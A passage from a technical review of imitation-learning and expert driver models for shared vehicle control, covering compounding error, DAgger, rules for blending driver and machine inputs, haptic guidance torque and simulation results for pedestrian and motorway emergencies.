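Behaviour cloning, a simple form of imitation learning, trains a model to reproduce recorded actions. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates the penalties that would make the expert's behaviour the best choice, such as the penalty for passing close to a parked car or braking hard. A planner can then look for the action with the lowest total penalty in a new situation. Shimosaka and colleagues used this approach to model defensive driving on residential roads. The risk potential fitted by Inoue and colleagues is closely related, because the experts' paths determine the relative penalties for approaching each hazard.

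A learned cost function can carry over to new places better than learned actions can. An expert may slow down beside a van on a narrow street and steer well clear of it on a wide one, for the same reason. However, many different cost functions can explain the same drives. Uneventful drives also provide little evidence of the choices an expert would make in an emergency, such as how much risk of hitting the kerb they would accept to avoid a cyclist.

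Wang and Zhang write that deep inverse reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, can imitate expert drivers and has shown promise at complex intersections. But like Du and colleagues, they warn of poor performance in unfamiliar dangerous situations, and add that learned planners are hard to verify. They designed a risk field by hand for their own planner.

### Why small errors grow

A model can closely match an expert on recorded drives and still fail when it steers the car. If it steers slightly too far left, the car enters a position the expert never occupied. The model has no example to follow there, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes the car further from the expert's path.

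Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

J is the total cost over T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the model chooses a different action from the expert in the situations the expert visits. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can be up to 10. If an error had no effect on later steps, the expected extra cost would be at most εT, or 0.1.

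The square arises because an early error can spoil all the remaining steps. Suppose a mistake adds a penalty of 1 at that step and every later one. A mistake at the first step then adds 100, a mistake at the second adds 99, and so on. If the chance of a mistake is 0.001 at each step, the expected penalty is about 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or roughly 5. This is half the bound but 50 times the expected penalty if each mistake affected only its own step.

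Counting actions as right or wrong works better for a choice between a few buttons than for a steering angle, which almost never matches the expert's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, even if the expert acts smoothly and the system recovers from small disturbances by itself. An error that grew by 5% per step would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

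The proof applies to any method that learns only from expert demonstrations and produces a smooth, simple controller, including inverse reinforcement learning if the model gets no further practice. If the system can be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues show that no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in error, however complex the controller.

These are worst cases, and the mathematical systems in the proofs are not models of cars. The proofs also assume that the learner does not know how its actions affect the system. Car makers know quite well how a car responds to its controls in ordinary driving, and the risk potential method uses that knowledge to predict each path. It is therefore less exposed to this problem than a network that learns steering angles from recordings alone.

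Imitating expert drivers can work for lane keeping. Lee and colleagues made the steering guidance strong enough for a novice to complete the course without holding the wheel, as long as the novice used the pedals properly. The five distances to the road edge probably help because they change when the car drifts. Experienced drivers also wander a little within their lane, so their recordings contain many small corrections.

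In shared control, the driver and the model both affect where the car goes. An attentive driver can stop the model's errors from growing. But a novice may put the car in a position or at a speed that no expert would have chosen, and the model's error rate can then be much higher than the rate measured on experts' drives.

### What corrective data change

One remedy is to collect examples of what an expert would do after the model has gone wrong. Ross and colleagues do this with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). An expert demonstrates the task, and the researchers train a model on the recording. They then let the model drive, ask the expert for the correct action in each situation it reaches, add these answers to the data, and retrain the model. They repeat these steps several times and keep the version that performs best.

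Researchers tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart could fall off. The model only steered, five times a second, while the kart moved at a fixed speed. When the researchers trained it on the expert's own laps, adding more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were too similar to teach recovery. With DAgger, which adds the expert's corrections of the model's driving to the training data, the model almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. This supports recording corrections rather than more good driving, although a game without traffic is much easier than a road.

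With such data, the bound becomes

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + uεT.

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With the same ε and T as before, the extra cost is at most 0.1 if u is 1, and 0.5 if u is 5. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound is 10 again.

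The guarantee is weakest in emergencies, when mistakes are most serious. On a clear, straight road, an expert can correct a poor steering movement within a second or two, so u is small. But one second before a collision, a swerve in the wrong direction may be impossible to undo, so u may be large.

Letting a half-trained model steer a real car to find out where it goes wrong would be dangerous. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that repeated rounds of running the model and collecting more expert data are not always necessary. Under their assumptions, it is enough to disturb some of the expert's actions during recording and store how the expert responds. In a simulated running task, sufficiently strong disturbances improved the model about as much as methods that use repeated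 rounds. For driving, a motor could nudge the steering wheel while an instructor drives on a test course, so that the data show how the instructor returns to the path.

Zhang and colleagues also studied models that predict a short sequence of actions and carry it out without checking the result of each action. This can prevent exponential error growth without new data, but the proof requires a system that settles by itself after a disturbance, and a car's position on the road does not. With the wheels straight and a heading error of 1°, a car at 20 m/s drifts sideways by 0.35 m every second. The approach should work better if the model outputs a path and a separate controller keeps the car on it.

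Small nudges to the steering wheel add data only near the expert's normal path. They do not show what an expert does when a pedestrian steps out or the car in front stops suddenly, so researchers still need to stage those events or find them in near-miss records.

### What each model does in an emergency

Suppose that two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 15 m apart, and the one in front brakes at 9.8 m/s². The car behind can brake at 5.9 m/s². The stopping formula covers this case if we subtract the distance that the front car needs to stop:

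gap needed = Vτ + V²/(2a) − V²/(2b),

where b is the front car's deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, the car behind needs a gap of about 13.5 m and stops just in time. With a reaction time of 1 s, it needs about 20 m and hits the car in front. The formula requires no recording of a similar emergency, although its answer is only as good as the assumed reaction time and braking.

Zhou and colleagues' replay model would output whatever the expert did at the nearest recorded time and place. It cannot compute a stronger response. The networks trained by Lee and colleagues would keep guiding the steering and accelerator as if the lane were empty, because their input does not include the car in front.

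He and colleagues could calculate a risk for this event, but it would be extreme. If the driver behind does not react, the closing speed after one second is 9.8 m/s, which alone multiplies the risk by about 18,000. Ordinary motorway recordings probably contain few such moments, so the acceleration the surface gives there would depend mainly on the curve-fitting method rather than on drivers' measured responses.

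A risk potential combined with equations for the car's motion can extrapolate further. If the potential includes the moving car in front and the candidate actions include full braking, a computer can compare stopping with swerving in a situation no expert recorded. A planner that uses costs from inverse reinforcement learning can do the same. Simple equations for the car's motion become inaccurate as the tyres approach their limits. The balance between risk and smoothness also still comes from calm driving, and an expert might not make the same trade-off in an emergency.

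Raksincharoensak divides the driver model into three layers. The basic layer follows the road and the car in front and steers around visible obstacles. The second layer, which Raksincharoensak calls the core technology of the project, anticipates hidden hazards and slows the car early. The third is automatic emergency braking and steering, which acts just before a crash. In this design, the expert's anticipation mainly means that the car is moving more slowly and has more room when an emergency begins, and the emergency system then has to avoid the collision.

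## How the expert model shares control with the driver

An expert driver model only suggests a steering angle or braking level. The driver is also steering and braking, so the system needs a rule for combining the two inputs. The rule can matter as much as the model, because the same expert output can stop the car or barely slow it, depending on how much control authority the rule gives the model.

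Marcano and colleagues distinguish input mixing from haptic guidance. In input mixing, a computer reads the driver's controls, combines them with the model's output and sends the result to the car. Zhou and colleagues explain that drivers then notice the automation by observing how the car moves. With haptic guidance, the driver and the automation both apply torque to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel which way the automation is steering. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) uses haptic guidance to teach advanced driving skills.

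### A fixed blend

The simplest way to mix the inputs is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α) · u_driver + α · u_expert,

where u is the command the car receives and α is the system's share. Zhou and colleagues set α to 0.5 and kept it there throughout the shared drives.

If the expert input is 60% braking and the driver does nothing, the car brakes at 30%, so a distracted driver gets some help, but only half the braking the model calculated. If the expert input is zero, the car brakes at 40% when the driver brakes at 80%, and at only 50% when the driver presses the pedal to the floor.

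This is a serious problem if the stored drive does not include the emergency. The expert in Zhou and colleagues' recording was following another car at a steady distance, so the stored brake input may be zero when the participant needs to stop. Suppose full braking gives 8 m/s² and deceleration is proportional to the command. From 50 km/h, the car needs 12 m to stop with full braking and 24 m with half braking, not counting the driver's reaction time. The expert may also have been pressing the accelerator at that point in the recording. Zhou and colleagues recorded the two pedals separately and describe no rule that cancels the expert's accelerator input when the driver brakes.

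The car that Saito and colleagues tested in Tokyo avoids this by applying the stronger of the two brake commands. In the same two cases, it would brake at 60% and 80%. This rule doesn't carry over to steering, because a larger steering angle is not necessarily safer. With a fixed half share, a driver who wants to go straight while the expert input is 10° to the left has to hold the wheel 10° to the right.

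A poor result with a fixed blend of driver and model input is hard to interpret, because the expert model may have been wrong or the blend may have weakened the driver's correct input.

### Authority that follows the driver's deviation

He and colleagues use the same weighted average but let α grow as the driver's acceleration departs from the average response in their motorway recordings. If δ is the size of the difference and σ is the standard deviation of the recorded drivers' accelerations at the same level of risk, then

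α = (δ − σ) / (2σ), for δ between σ and 3σ.

The driver has full control when δ, the difference between the driver's braking and the average response, is below σ. The system has full control when δ is above 3σ. With σ = 0.5 m/s² and δ = 1.0 m/s², they share control equally (α = 0.5). Suppose the average response is to brake at 2 m/s², the driver brakes at 1 m/s², and the system's command is to brake at 4 m/s². The car then brakes at 2.5 m/s², which is harder than the average response because the system's command comes from a separate car-following formula.

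Earlier rules reduced the driver's authority when the driver was tired or the surroundings were dangerous, so a driver responding correctly to a danger could still lose authority over the car. He et al. designed the rule to correct this fault. Measuring the driver's response directly is better, but it has two drawbacks.

The system intervenes in a lot of normal driving. If the recorded accelerations follow a normal distribution, about 32% of them are more than one standard deviation from the average, and the system would have some authority at all of those moments. Its average share over the whole drive would be only about 8%. Averaging δ over time, as He and colleagues do, should reduce both figures.

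The other drawback, that cautious drivers also lose authority, is more dangerous in an emergency. Suppose a driver brakes at 8 m/s² for a pedestrian. He and colleagues built their risk model for motorway traffic, so it might not account for the pedestrian, and the average response might be no braking. With σ = 0.5 m/s², the driver's braking is far more than 3σ from that average, and the formula would soon give the system full control. A designer could prevent this by counting only deviations that increase the danger.

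*Human Machine Co-driving Strategy Based on Risk Assessment Under Car Following Conditions* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the unnecessary interventions with a system that takes authority according to the driver's deviation only when the inverse of time to collision (TTC) exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 0.25 per second, for example, the system would not take authority until TTC fell below 4 s. This condition suits car following, but not a parked van that may hide a pedestrian, because there is no TTC yet.

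### A guidance torque on the wheel

Inoue leaves the steering wheel connected to the front wheels and adds a motor torque to the driver's own. The torque is proportional to the gap between the expert model's steering angle θ* and the actual angle θ:

T = K(θ* − θ).

Inoue's simulator experiment on parked vehicles used K = 4 newton metres per radian. At that value, a gap of 0.1 radians (about 6°) between the two angles produces a torque of 0.4 newton metres, and a gap of 30° produces 2.1. The torque is zero when the angles match.

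Torque can let the driver feel a steering mistake sooner than a path on a screen would show it. The torque depends directly on the steering angle, but the car has to turn and then drift sideways before the error in its position becomes visible.

To find the motor's share of the steering, Inoue calculated how the car would turn at 40 km/h if the driver applied no torque. In a steady turn, it would reach 55% of the expert model's target turning rate. Inoue interprets this as the machine doing 55% of the steering and the driver 45%, and cites earlier research by Iwano and colleagues in which an even split combined good obstacle avoidance with good steering feel. This interpretation assumes that the driver and the system are steering toward the same path. This form of shared control also differs from a fixed blend with α = 0.55, because a driver who disagrees with the system can still turn the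 wheel to any angle by pushing harder.

To follow the expert's path more closely without a larger K, which would oppose the driver more, Inoue adds yaw-moment control. It turns the car by driving or braking the left and right rear wheels differently. In its basic form, the turning moment is

M = K_M · θ / n,

where n is the steering ratio. With K_M = 40,000 newton metres per radian and n = 17, turning the steering wheel by 30° adds about 1,230 newton metres. On Inoue's simulated car, this means about 800 N more forward force on one rear wheel and 800 N less on the other.

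Yaw-moment control reduces the load on the steering motor. At 60 km/h, each newton metre on the steering wheel produces a sideways acceleration of 0.92 m/s², compared with 0.76 m/s² without yaw-moment control, so the same turn takes about 17% less torque. For parked vehicles, Inoue adds a term that corrects errors in the turning rate. At 40 km/h, the two terms together raise the machine's share from 0.55 to 0.77 without changing K.

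The basic form makes the car easier to turn in whichever direction the driver steers, even away from the expert's path. The added term pushes the car towards the expert's turning rate. It acts through the rear wheels, so the driver cannot feel it directly as a force on the steering wheel.

### Intervention only outside a safe range

The three rules above compare the driver with a single reference. Chen, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2020), in *Realization and Evaluation of an Instructor-Like Assistance System for Collision Avoidance*, instead calculate a range of safe steering angles and a maximum safe acceleration. The driver has full control within these limits. The researchers argue that drivers usually choose a safe area of the road rather than follow an exact path, so correcting every departure from one path would be unnatural.

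A computer finds the limits by predicting the car's path for different steering angles and checking whether it stays inside a safe region beside the obstacle. With 1,000 possible angles and 20 steps into the future, checking every combination would take 20,000 calculations. Chen and colleagues assume that a larger steering angle always puts the car further to one side. This lets the computer repeatedly halve the search range, so it needs only about 400 calculations, few enough to do while driving.

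If the steering angle θ passes the upper limit θ_max, the size of the correcting torque is

T = K(θ − θ_max) + D · dθ/dt,

where the last part depends on how fast the wheel is turning. The same rule applies at the lower limit. For braking, the system presses the pedal in proportion to the excess acceleration. Chen and colleagues cap the steering torque at 0.4 newton metres and the braking at 30% of pedal travel. With Inoue's value of K, the motor would reach this torque at a gap of only 6° and keep increasing it beyond that.

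The caps keep the driver in charge, but they also limit what the system can do in an emergency. If a pedestrian steps out just ahead and the driver does not brake, 30% of pedal travel is unlikely to stop the car in time, so the system depends on slowing the car earlier.

This is only similar to expert shared control. Chen and colleagues suggest deriving the safe region from driving data, but in their experiments they assume a formula for its shape. The rule would work equally well with limits taken from expert recordings, such as the smallest gap and highest speed at which instructors pass a parked vehicle.

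### Why an expert's path can feel wrong

A driver can disagree with an expert model without making a mistake. Suppose a driver takes the same path around a parked vehicle as the expert but starts to steer half a second later. If both turn the wheel at 0.5 radians per second, their steering angles differ by 0.25 radians while both are turning. For that difference, Inoue's rule gives a torque of 1 newton metre, even though both ways of passing may be safe.

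Sometimes the expert model responds to something the driver has not thought of. If the car slows down beside a van with nobody in sight, the driver may see no reason for it and press the accelerator. In principle, this disagreement can tell the driver that the system is treating the van as a hazard, but the driver has to infer that from a force on the pedal or wheel. Chen and colleagues show a warning light before the system intervenes, partly because sudden assistance could startle the driver. A driver who responds quickly to the light may avoid the intervention altogether.

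Drivers also experience the same torque differently. Inoue cites an experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues in which 32 people drove with continuous guidance of equal strength, and some found it too strong. Setting the strength for each driver would require a reliable measure of individual differences, so Inoue rejects that option in favor of yaw-moment control.

Stronger guidance can also reduce conflict, however. In *Driver's acceptance of trajectory type in trajectory-driven Haptic Shared Control*, Ghys (2020) compared two levels of a torque that anticipates the coming bend. The higher level, 0.92, reduced conflict by up to 87% compared with 0.5, and drivers preferred it. Ghys also cites research in which drivers felt punished by corrective torque, which starts after they have departed from the path. Inoue's torque is partly corrective, since it is zero until the driver's angle differs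 from the expert's. It would probably be more comfortable if the system also supplied most of the torque needed for the turn in advance.

### Individual references or one expert norm

Some researchers use a "human-compatible reference", a path that resembles how people drive. It can be an average for a group of drivers or a path fitted to one person. Ghys compared both kinds with the centre of the lane, using drivers with two styles of taking bends in a fixed-speed simulator. One group cut bends in a way that needs less steering and leaves more time before the car would cross the edge of its lane, so its average path is the closest in the experiment to an expert's.

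The individual path consistently produced the least conflict. Some drivers adapted to the guidance, and for them the average path of their own group also worked well. Drivers did not accept more efficient or safer paths more readily, which suggests that they may not recognise an expert's path as better and follow it willingly.

But low conflict with the driver is a poor test of a safety system, because a system that steered exactly as the driver would could avoid all conflict without correcting any errors. Ghys studied bends without hazards, where several paths are safe and comfort is a sensible way to choose between them. Next to a parked van, a personal reference based on a driver who always passes too fast would also be too fast.

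The case for a single expert norm is strongest when the driver's own habits are the problem. *Intelligent Driving System for Safer Automobiles* (Inoue, Raksincharoensak and Inoue, 2017) describes the use of an experienced driver model to make up for declining recognition and decision-making in elderly drivers. A reference learned from those drivers could copy the decline. A single norm is also easier to check, because engineers can test one set of speeds and clearances instead of a different set for every owner.

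A designer can combine the two approaches by using them for different purposes. Chen and colleagues do this to some extent. Their safe region is the same for every driver, but they predict the car's movement with a risk potential fitted to the individual driver. The prediction at step i gives a weight of cⁱ to the physics of the car and the rest to the driver's habits, where c is slightly below 1. If c is 0.95, physics has 95% of the weight at the first step and 36% at the twentieth. The system can therefore allow for a driver who habitually moves out late without treating late steering as the goal.

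*A game-theoretic driver steering model with individual risk perception field generation* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much risk a particular driver perceives, based on the injury that a collision could cause. It uses this estimate to model how the driver steers together with the automation. The model is game-theoretic, meaning that each side's best steering depends on what the other does. This could help a system predict that a driver will resist a correction and choose a gentler one. The model does not establish whether the driver perceives the risk correctly.

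A sensible system would adapt the timing and feel of the steering to the individual driver, but take its maximum speed and minimum clearance near a hazard from experts. This would remove most of the conflict between driver and system in bends, and the system would still oppose a driver who passes a van too fast.

Marcano and colleagues conclude in their review that including a driver model helps reduce conflict at the steering wheel. This finding supports using models that predict what the driver will do. It is weaker support for expert models, which prescribe what an expert would do and can increase conflict if the driver intends something different.

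### Overriding the system

Whether a driver can override the system depends mainly on the combination rule. With Inoue's guidance torque, holding the wheel 30° away from the expert's angle takes about 11 N of extra force at the rim of a wheel with a 19 cm radius, roughly the weight of a litre of water. Chen and colleagues' cap corresponds to about 2 N. An alert driver can easily resist either. Raksincharoensak chose haptic control so that the system can intervene early and the driver can still override it.

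Mixing the inputs gives the driver less freedom. Under Zhou and colleagues' fixed blend, the driver alone can never apply more than half of the car's braking. Under He and colleagues' rule, resisting the system leaves the driver with less authority the further their actions depart from the average response. He and colleagues check only the driver's actions against this standard. They suggest checking the system's actions against it too once such systems can handle the whole driving task, which would at least stop a bad command from getting full control.

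An easy override also lets a startled driver block a correct manoeuvre. If the driver holds the wheel straight while the system is steering around a pedestrian, a motor limited to 0.4 newton metres will not turn it. No single level of authority is right for both a driver who has seen something the sensors missed and a driver who has seen nothing. The car would need some evidence of what the driver has seen, such as where they are looking. Marcano and colleagues found that driver state strongly influences how published systems calculate authority.

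### When the system intervenes

Early intervention leaves more room to stop but produces more false alarms. Waiting until a collision is about to become unavoidable would prevent nearly all of these false alarms. At 50 km/h with braking of 5.9 m/s², that point is about 16 m from a stationary obstacle. The system would then have to brake fully at once, much like automatic emergency braking, and would lose the early slowing that makes an expert model useful.

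A rule that relies on the driver's deviation cannot act until the driver has done something wrong, so some delay is unavoidable. He and colleagues average the deviation over a period of up to 1 s so that authority does not jump back and forth, and they shorten this period when the risk fluctuates. Suppose a driver suddenly brakes 3 m/s² less than the reference and σ is 0.5 m/s². With a 1 s period, the system starts to share control after about 0.17 s and has full control after 0.5 s, when a car at 50 km/h has travelled 7 m. If the standard deviation of the risk equals its average, the period shrinks to 0.37 s and the system has full control after about 0.18 s. Smoothing the risk itself adds a further delay.

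Researchers have more recently tried to detect the driver's difficulty sooner. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Allocating control authority based on driving risk and driver's ability*, recorded people following another car in a simulator. They estimate risk from TTC, braking time and the time until the car would cross a lane marking. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses acceleration and steering to predict how much the driver's ability to follow the car ahead has declined. Authority depends on thresholds for both risk and ability.

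The model would have intervened 0.62 s before the driver braked in crashes and 1.03 s before in near-crashes. Braking at 5.9 m/s² for 0.62 s slows the car by 13 km/h, which could prevent a crash or make it much less severe. If the model had a fixed half share of control and the driver was not yet braking, the reduction would be half as large. Li and colleagues report an effective identification rate of 87%, so the model misses some cases. The timings are based on recorded drives, and drivers who felt the brakes come on might have reacted differently.

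### Keeping the combination stable

Two controllers that each work well alone can be unstable together. If a car is 40 cm too far left, the driver and a guidance motor may each apply enough torque to correct the whole error. Their torques add up, so the car overshoots to the right, and both then correct to the left. A delay in the driver's response makes this worse. Giving each controller's correction a fixed weight of one half makes the problem less likely, because the two then add up to one full correction.

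Stronger power assistance would also help the guidance motor turn the car, but it cancels some of the tyres' natural tendency to straighten the wheel. In Inoue's calculations, this makes the steering respond more slowly and its oscillations take longer to die out. Yaw-moment control gives a similar improvement in following the expert's turning rate without this loss of damping, because the front wheels need to turn less. The calculations leave out the driver's torque and the twisting of the steering column, so they do not prove that the car, driver and motor are stable together.

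Such a proof requires a model of how the driver reacts to the assistance. Chen and colleagues say this is why they have left a rigorous stability analysis for later work. In *Driver-Automation Shared Lane-Keeping Robust Control*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024) fit a steering model to the driver in advance, combine it with equations for the car and the road, and design a controller that limits the effect of changing curvature and model errors. Authority then shifts smoothly according to the driver's steering and the car's position in the lane.

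This approach is relatively easy to apply to lane keeping, because the driver's steering is regular enough to model in advance. In an emergency, the same driver may freeze, brake or swerve, and a controller designed around their ordinary steering may no longer be stable.

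## Results from computer simulation

In a computer simulation, researchers can put a pedestrian in front of a car hundreds of times, with and without assistance, without hurting anyone. But they have to replace the driver with a recording, a formula or a fixed assumption. The two simulations most relevant to expert shared control cover a pedestrian hidden by a parked vehicle and dangerous moments on a motorway.

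### Slowing down before a pedestrian appears

In 2017, Inoue and colleagues simulated a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. They compared a car that relied on emergency braking alone with one that the expert model had already slowed. When the pedestrian appeared 12 m ahead, emergency braking alone could not prevent the collision even at 0.8 g (about 7.8 m/s²), which is close to the limit on a dry road. The slowed car could stop in time by braking at 0.4 g. When the pedestrian appeared 8 m ahead, the slowed car needed 0.8 g.

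The slowed car's two results are consistent with a speed of about 28.5 km/h and a half-second delay before the brakes act. At that speed, the car travels 4 m during the delay and then needs another 8 m to stop at 0.4 g, or 4 m at 0.8 g. With the same delay and 0.8 g braking, a car travelling at 40 km/h needs 13.4 m to stop. It would hit a pedestrian 12 m away at about 17 km/h, and one 8 m away at about 33 km/h.

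Lower speed alone can therefore account for the whole gain. Any system that slowed the car to 28.5 km/h in time would do just as well, such as a fixed speed limit beside parked vehicles. The expert model contributes the choice of speed and the decision to slow down before anyone is visible. To find out whether the model works better than a simple rule, researchers would also have to simulate parked vehicles with nobody behind them, where slowing down adds travel time without preventing a collision.

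A quicker emergency brake could also achieve part of the gain. At 40 km/h, cutting the delay from 0.5 s to 0.37 s would be enough to stop within 12 m, but not within 8 m, because braking alone takes almost 7.9 m. The 8 m case therefore supports anticipation more strongly.

The model behind these results has passed only an easy test. *Motion Planning and Control of Autonomous Driving Intelligence System* (Raksincharoensak, Hasegawa and Nagai, 2016) compared simulations from the same kind of model with recordings of experienced drivers. The model matched how four experts drove past a parked vehicle, but recordings of the same four drivers had apparently been used to develop it. The match therefore does not show that the model can predict how another expert would pass a different vehicle on a different street. Fitting the model to three of the drivers and testing it on the fourth would have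 been a stronger check.

Nobody stepped into the road in the experts' recordings, so the emergency part of the simulation relies on physics. Physics is a sound basis for calculating stopping distance, but not for predicting how an expert would react.

### Sharing control on a motorway

He and colleagues simulated a driver and a system sharing control in 746 scenes in which the car in front braked sharply and 1,141 in which a car cut in from the next lane. Their system takes authority when the driver's acceleration departs from the average response in the highD recordings. A separate formula then supplies the system's acceleration:

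a = A [1 − v/v₀ − exp(1 − s/s₀)],

where v is the car's speed, v₀ is the desired speed, s is the distance to the vehicle in front and s₀ is the desired distance. A is the strongest acceleration from a standstill, here 4 m/s². On an empty road, the exponential term vanishes and the car settles at v₀. If the distance shrinks to s₀, the term equals 1 and the car brakes at 4v/v₀ m/s².

The desired distance depends mainly on how much more distance the assisted car needs to stop than the car in front. To make cautious, balanced and aggressive versions, He and colleagues changed the desired speed and the two braking strengths.

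| Version | Desired speed | Assisted car's hardest braking | Hardest braking expected of the car in front | Smallest distance significantly larger in braking scenes? | In cut-ins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80 km/h | 3 m/s² | 5 m/s² | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced | 100 km/h | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | Yes | No |
| Aggressive | 110 km/h | 5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | No | No |

From 100 km/h, a car needs 129 m to stop at 3 m/s² and 77 m at 5 m/s². The cautious settings therefore require a following distance of more than 50 m when both cars travel at that speed. With the balanced settings, the two stopping distances cancel out. The aggressive settings imply that the assisted car can stop in less distance than the car in front, which is a poor assumption when the car in front is braking as hard as it can.

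He and colleagues compared the smallest distance to the vehicle in front under shared control and with the driver alone. The statistically significant increases all had p < 0.01, but the paper does not state how large they were in metres. With hundreds of scenes, even a small increase can be significant. The paper also reports neither collisions nor time to collision (TTC), so it is unclear how many crashes the extra distance would have prevented.

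Sharing control was not always safer than unassisted driving. In the braking scene that He and colleagues plotted in detail, the aggressive version of shared control brought the car closer to the car ahead than the driver did alone.

All three versions used the same recordings to decide when to intervene, so their differences come from the settings in the table. Desired speed probably matters. At 100 km/h on an empty road, the cautious version would brake at 1 m/s² because its desired speed is 80 km/h. In the plotted scene, it drove clearly slower than the driver alone and held control for longer than the other versions. Much of the extra distance may therefore come from driving more slowly, as in the pedestrian simulation. He and colleagues did not test the cautious version with a fixed share of control, which would have helped show what the recordings added.

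Even a clear benefit from the recordings would not be a benefit from expertise, because they show average drivers.

The cut-in results were weaker, which He and colleagues attribute to the design of the assisting controller, as it handles only speed and following distance and cannot deal with a risk from the side. In the cut-in scene they plotted, the other car began to move across at about 2.5 s and finished at about 7 s. The system took some authority at the start of the manoeuvre because the driver's response differed from the recorded average. But the controller's command also differed from that average, so giving it more authority changed little. The speed was almost the same in all three shared runs as with the driver alone.

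This explanation is convincing, although a system that controls only speed could still slow down when another car begins to change lanes. The recordings contain drivers' responses to vehicles in neighbouring lanes. He and colleagues could have used those responses as the system's command, so that the assistance itself came from driving data. They say that their authority rule works with any controller and should give better results as controllers improve. That is plausible, but their simulations include only one type of controller.

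It is also hard to tell how dangerous the scenes were, because He and colleagues do not state how sharply the car in front had to brake for a scene to count as an emergency. *RESPOND* (2025), which tests decision-making for automated cars, used only 53 high-risk scenes from highD. Many of the 746 braking scenes may therefore have involved firm but ordinary braking, unless the researchers altered the recordings to make them more severe.

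### How the motorway simulation replaced the driver

He and colleagues do not explain how they produced the driver's input in the shared runs. They appear to have replayed the recorded driver's acceleration, and they describe no driver who reacts to the assistance.

If the simulation replayed a recorded driver, the results could be too good or too bad. For example, a driver may have braked at 3 m/s² in the recording because the car in front was close. In the simulation with shared control, the system has already slowed the car and the distance to the car in front is larger, but the replayed driver still brakes at 3 m/s². A real driver would probably brake less, which would use up some of the extra distance. Another driver might be startled when the car slowed by itself and brake harder than in the recording.

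Replayed traffic has a similar problem because recorded vehicles cannot respond to the assisted car. If it slows down earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind will not slow down with it, as it should. He and colleagues report only the distance in front, so their results do not show whether the cautious version moved some of the danger to the rear.

### More recent simulations

Researchers have since simulated shared control in more dangerous and more varied scenes. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) combines a driver's plan with one from VAD, a learned driving program. The simulated scenes included an opening car door, a closed motorway lane and an approaching fire engine. A large AI model that interprets images and text receives three camera frames and a description of what the driver is doing, then chooses one plan or combines the two. For example, it could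 combine a driver's intention to steer around an open door with the program's cautious handling of oncoming traffic.

For one test, Nguyen and colleagues created a "mock human" that proposed a correct plan in 75%, 50% or 25% of cases. A plan was correct if it avoided a collision and let the car finish its route. The system made the right choice in 100%, 93% and 90% of cases respectively, and never rejected a correct human plan. But with the least reliable mock human, one in five of the human plans the system accepted was wrong.

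In a larger test, the system asked for human input when the program's planned paths were inconsistent. Collisions occurred in 83 of 180 scenarios (46.11%) with the program alone and in 70 (38.89%) with shared control. The difference is encouraging, but it is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of runs are treated as independent, so chance could explain it.

These scenes are dangerous, but the study does not test an expert driver model. Nguyen and colleagues describe no recordings of skilled drivers, and they compare their system with full automation. The collision rates therefore show the effect of adding human input to the program, while the claim for expert shared control is about adding a model's help to a human driver. They also acknowledge that they did not test extensively with people driving.

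*Reinforcement Learning-Based Human Like Shared Control for Driver Vehicle Interactions* (2025) is closer to expert shared control in its method. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the automation's goals from "expert data". A second learning step sets the steering angle and the division of authority. The driver model includes the arm muscles, which affect how a driver resists or follows a moving wheel. In simulation, the system reproduced human driving more closely than existing methods that adapt the driver's authority. The researchers also tested it at several speeds with physical hardware connected to the simulation.

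However, the tasks were lane keeping and stability, with no imminent collision. "Expert" may not imply skill here, because in inverse reinforcement learning the word usually refers to whoever provides the examples. Resemblance to human driving is also a weak measure of safety, since people drive too close and too fast. The other study has dangerous scenes but no expert reference, so neither study combines the two.

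### What simulated drivers leave out

*Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) cites work by Bärgman, Boda and Dozza, who replayed traffic events with driver assistance added and found that the choice of driver model had a large effect on the estimated safety benefit. A slow simulated driver leaves more collisions for the system to prevent than a quick one, so the same system can appear much more useful when the simulated driver is slow.

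*Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2024) keeps the simulated driver's type and error the same throughout each run. This makes it easy to compare systems in six kinds of encounter, including a pedestrian and a bicycle cutting in, but it also means the driver cannot notice a warning and correct the error.

Other studies match the simulated driver to measurements. *Optimizing safety and comfort for distracted drivers via adaptive shared control* (Liao, Xing and colleagues, 2025) represents distraction on long bends by giving the simulated driver a longer reaction time and a shorter view ahead. Over 12 runs, this driver strayed 0.351 m from the path on average, close to the 0.345 m that earlier research had measured for distracted people on a bend with a radius of 200 m. The shared controller, which uses a risk potential and no expert data,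 then reduced the path error. But the measurements came from distracted people driving without this assistance. Someone who feels the car steering might look back at the road or spend longer on the phone.

*Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) models a less predictable driver, who switches at random between two ways of controlling speed, one for when the task feels easy and one for when it feels hard. The system can only estimate which one applies. In simulations based on recorded traffic, assistance reduced disturbances to the following car's speed and shortened lane changes. The study did not use an expert reference. The simulated driver responds to the surrounding traffic, which is an improvement on a replay, but the switching rates are constant, so assistance that makes the lane change easier does not make the driver switch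 to the easy mode more often.

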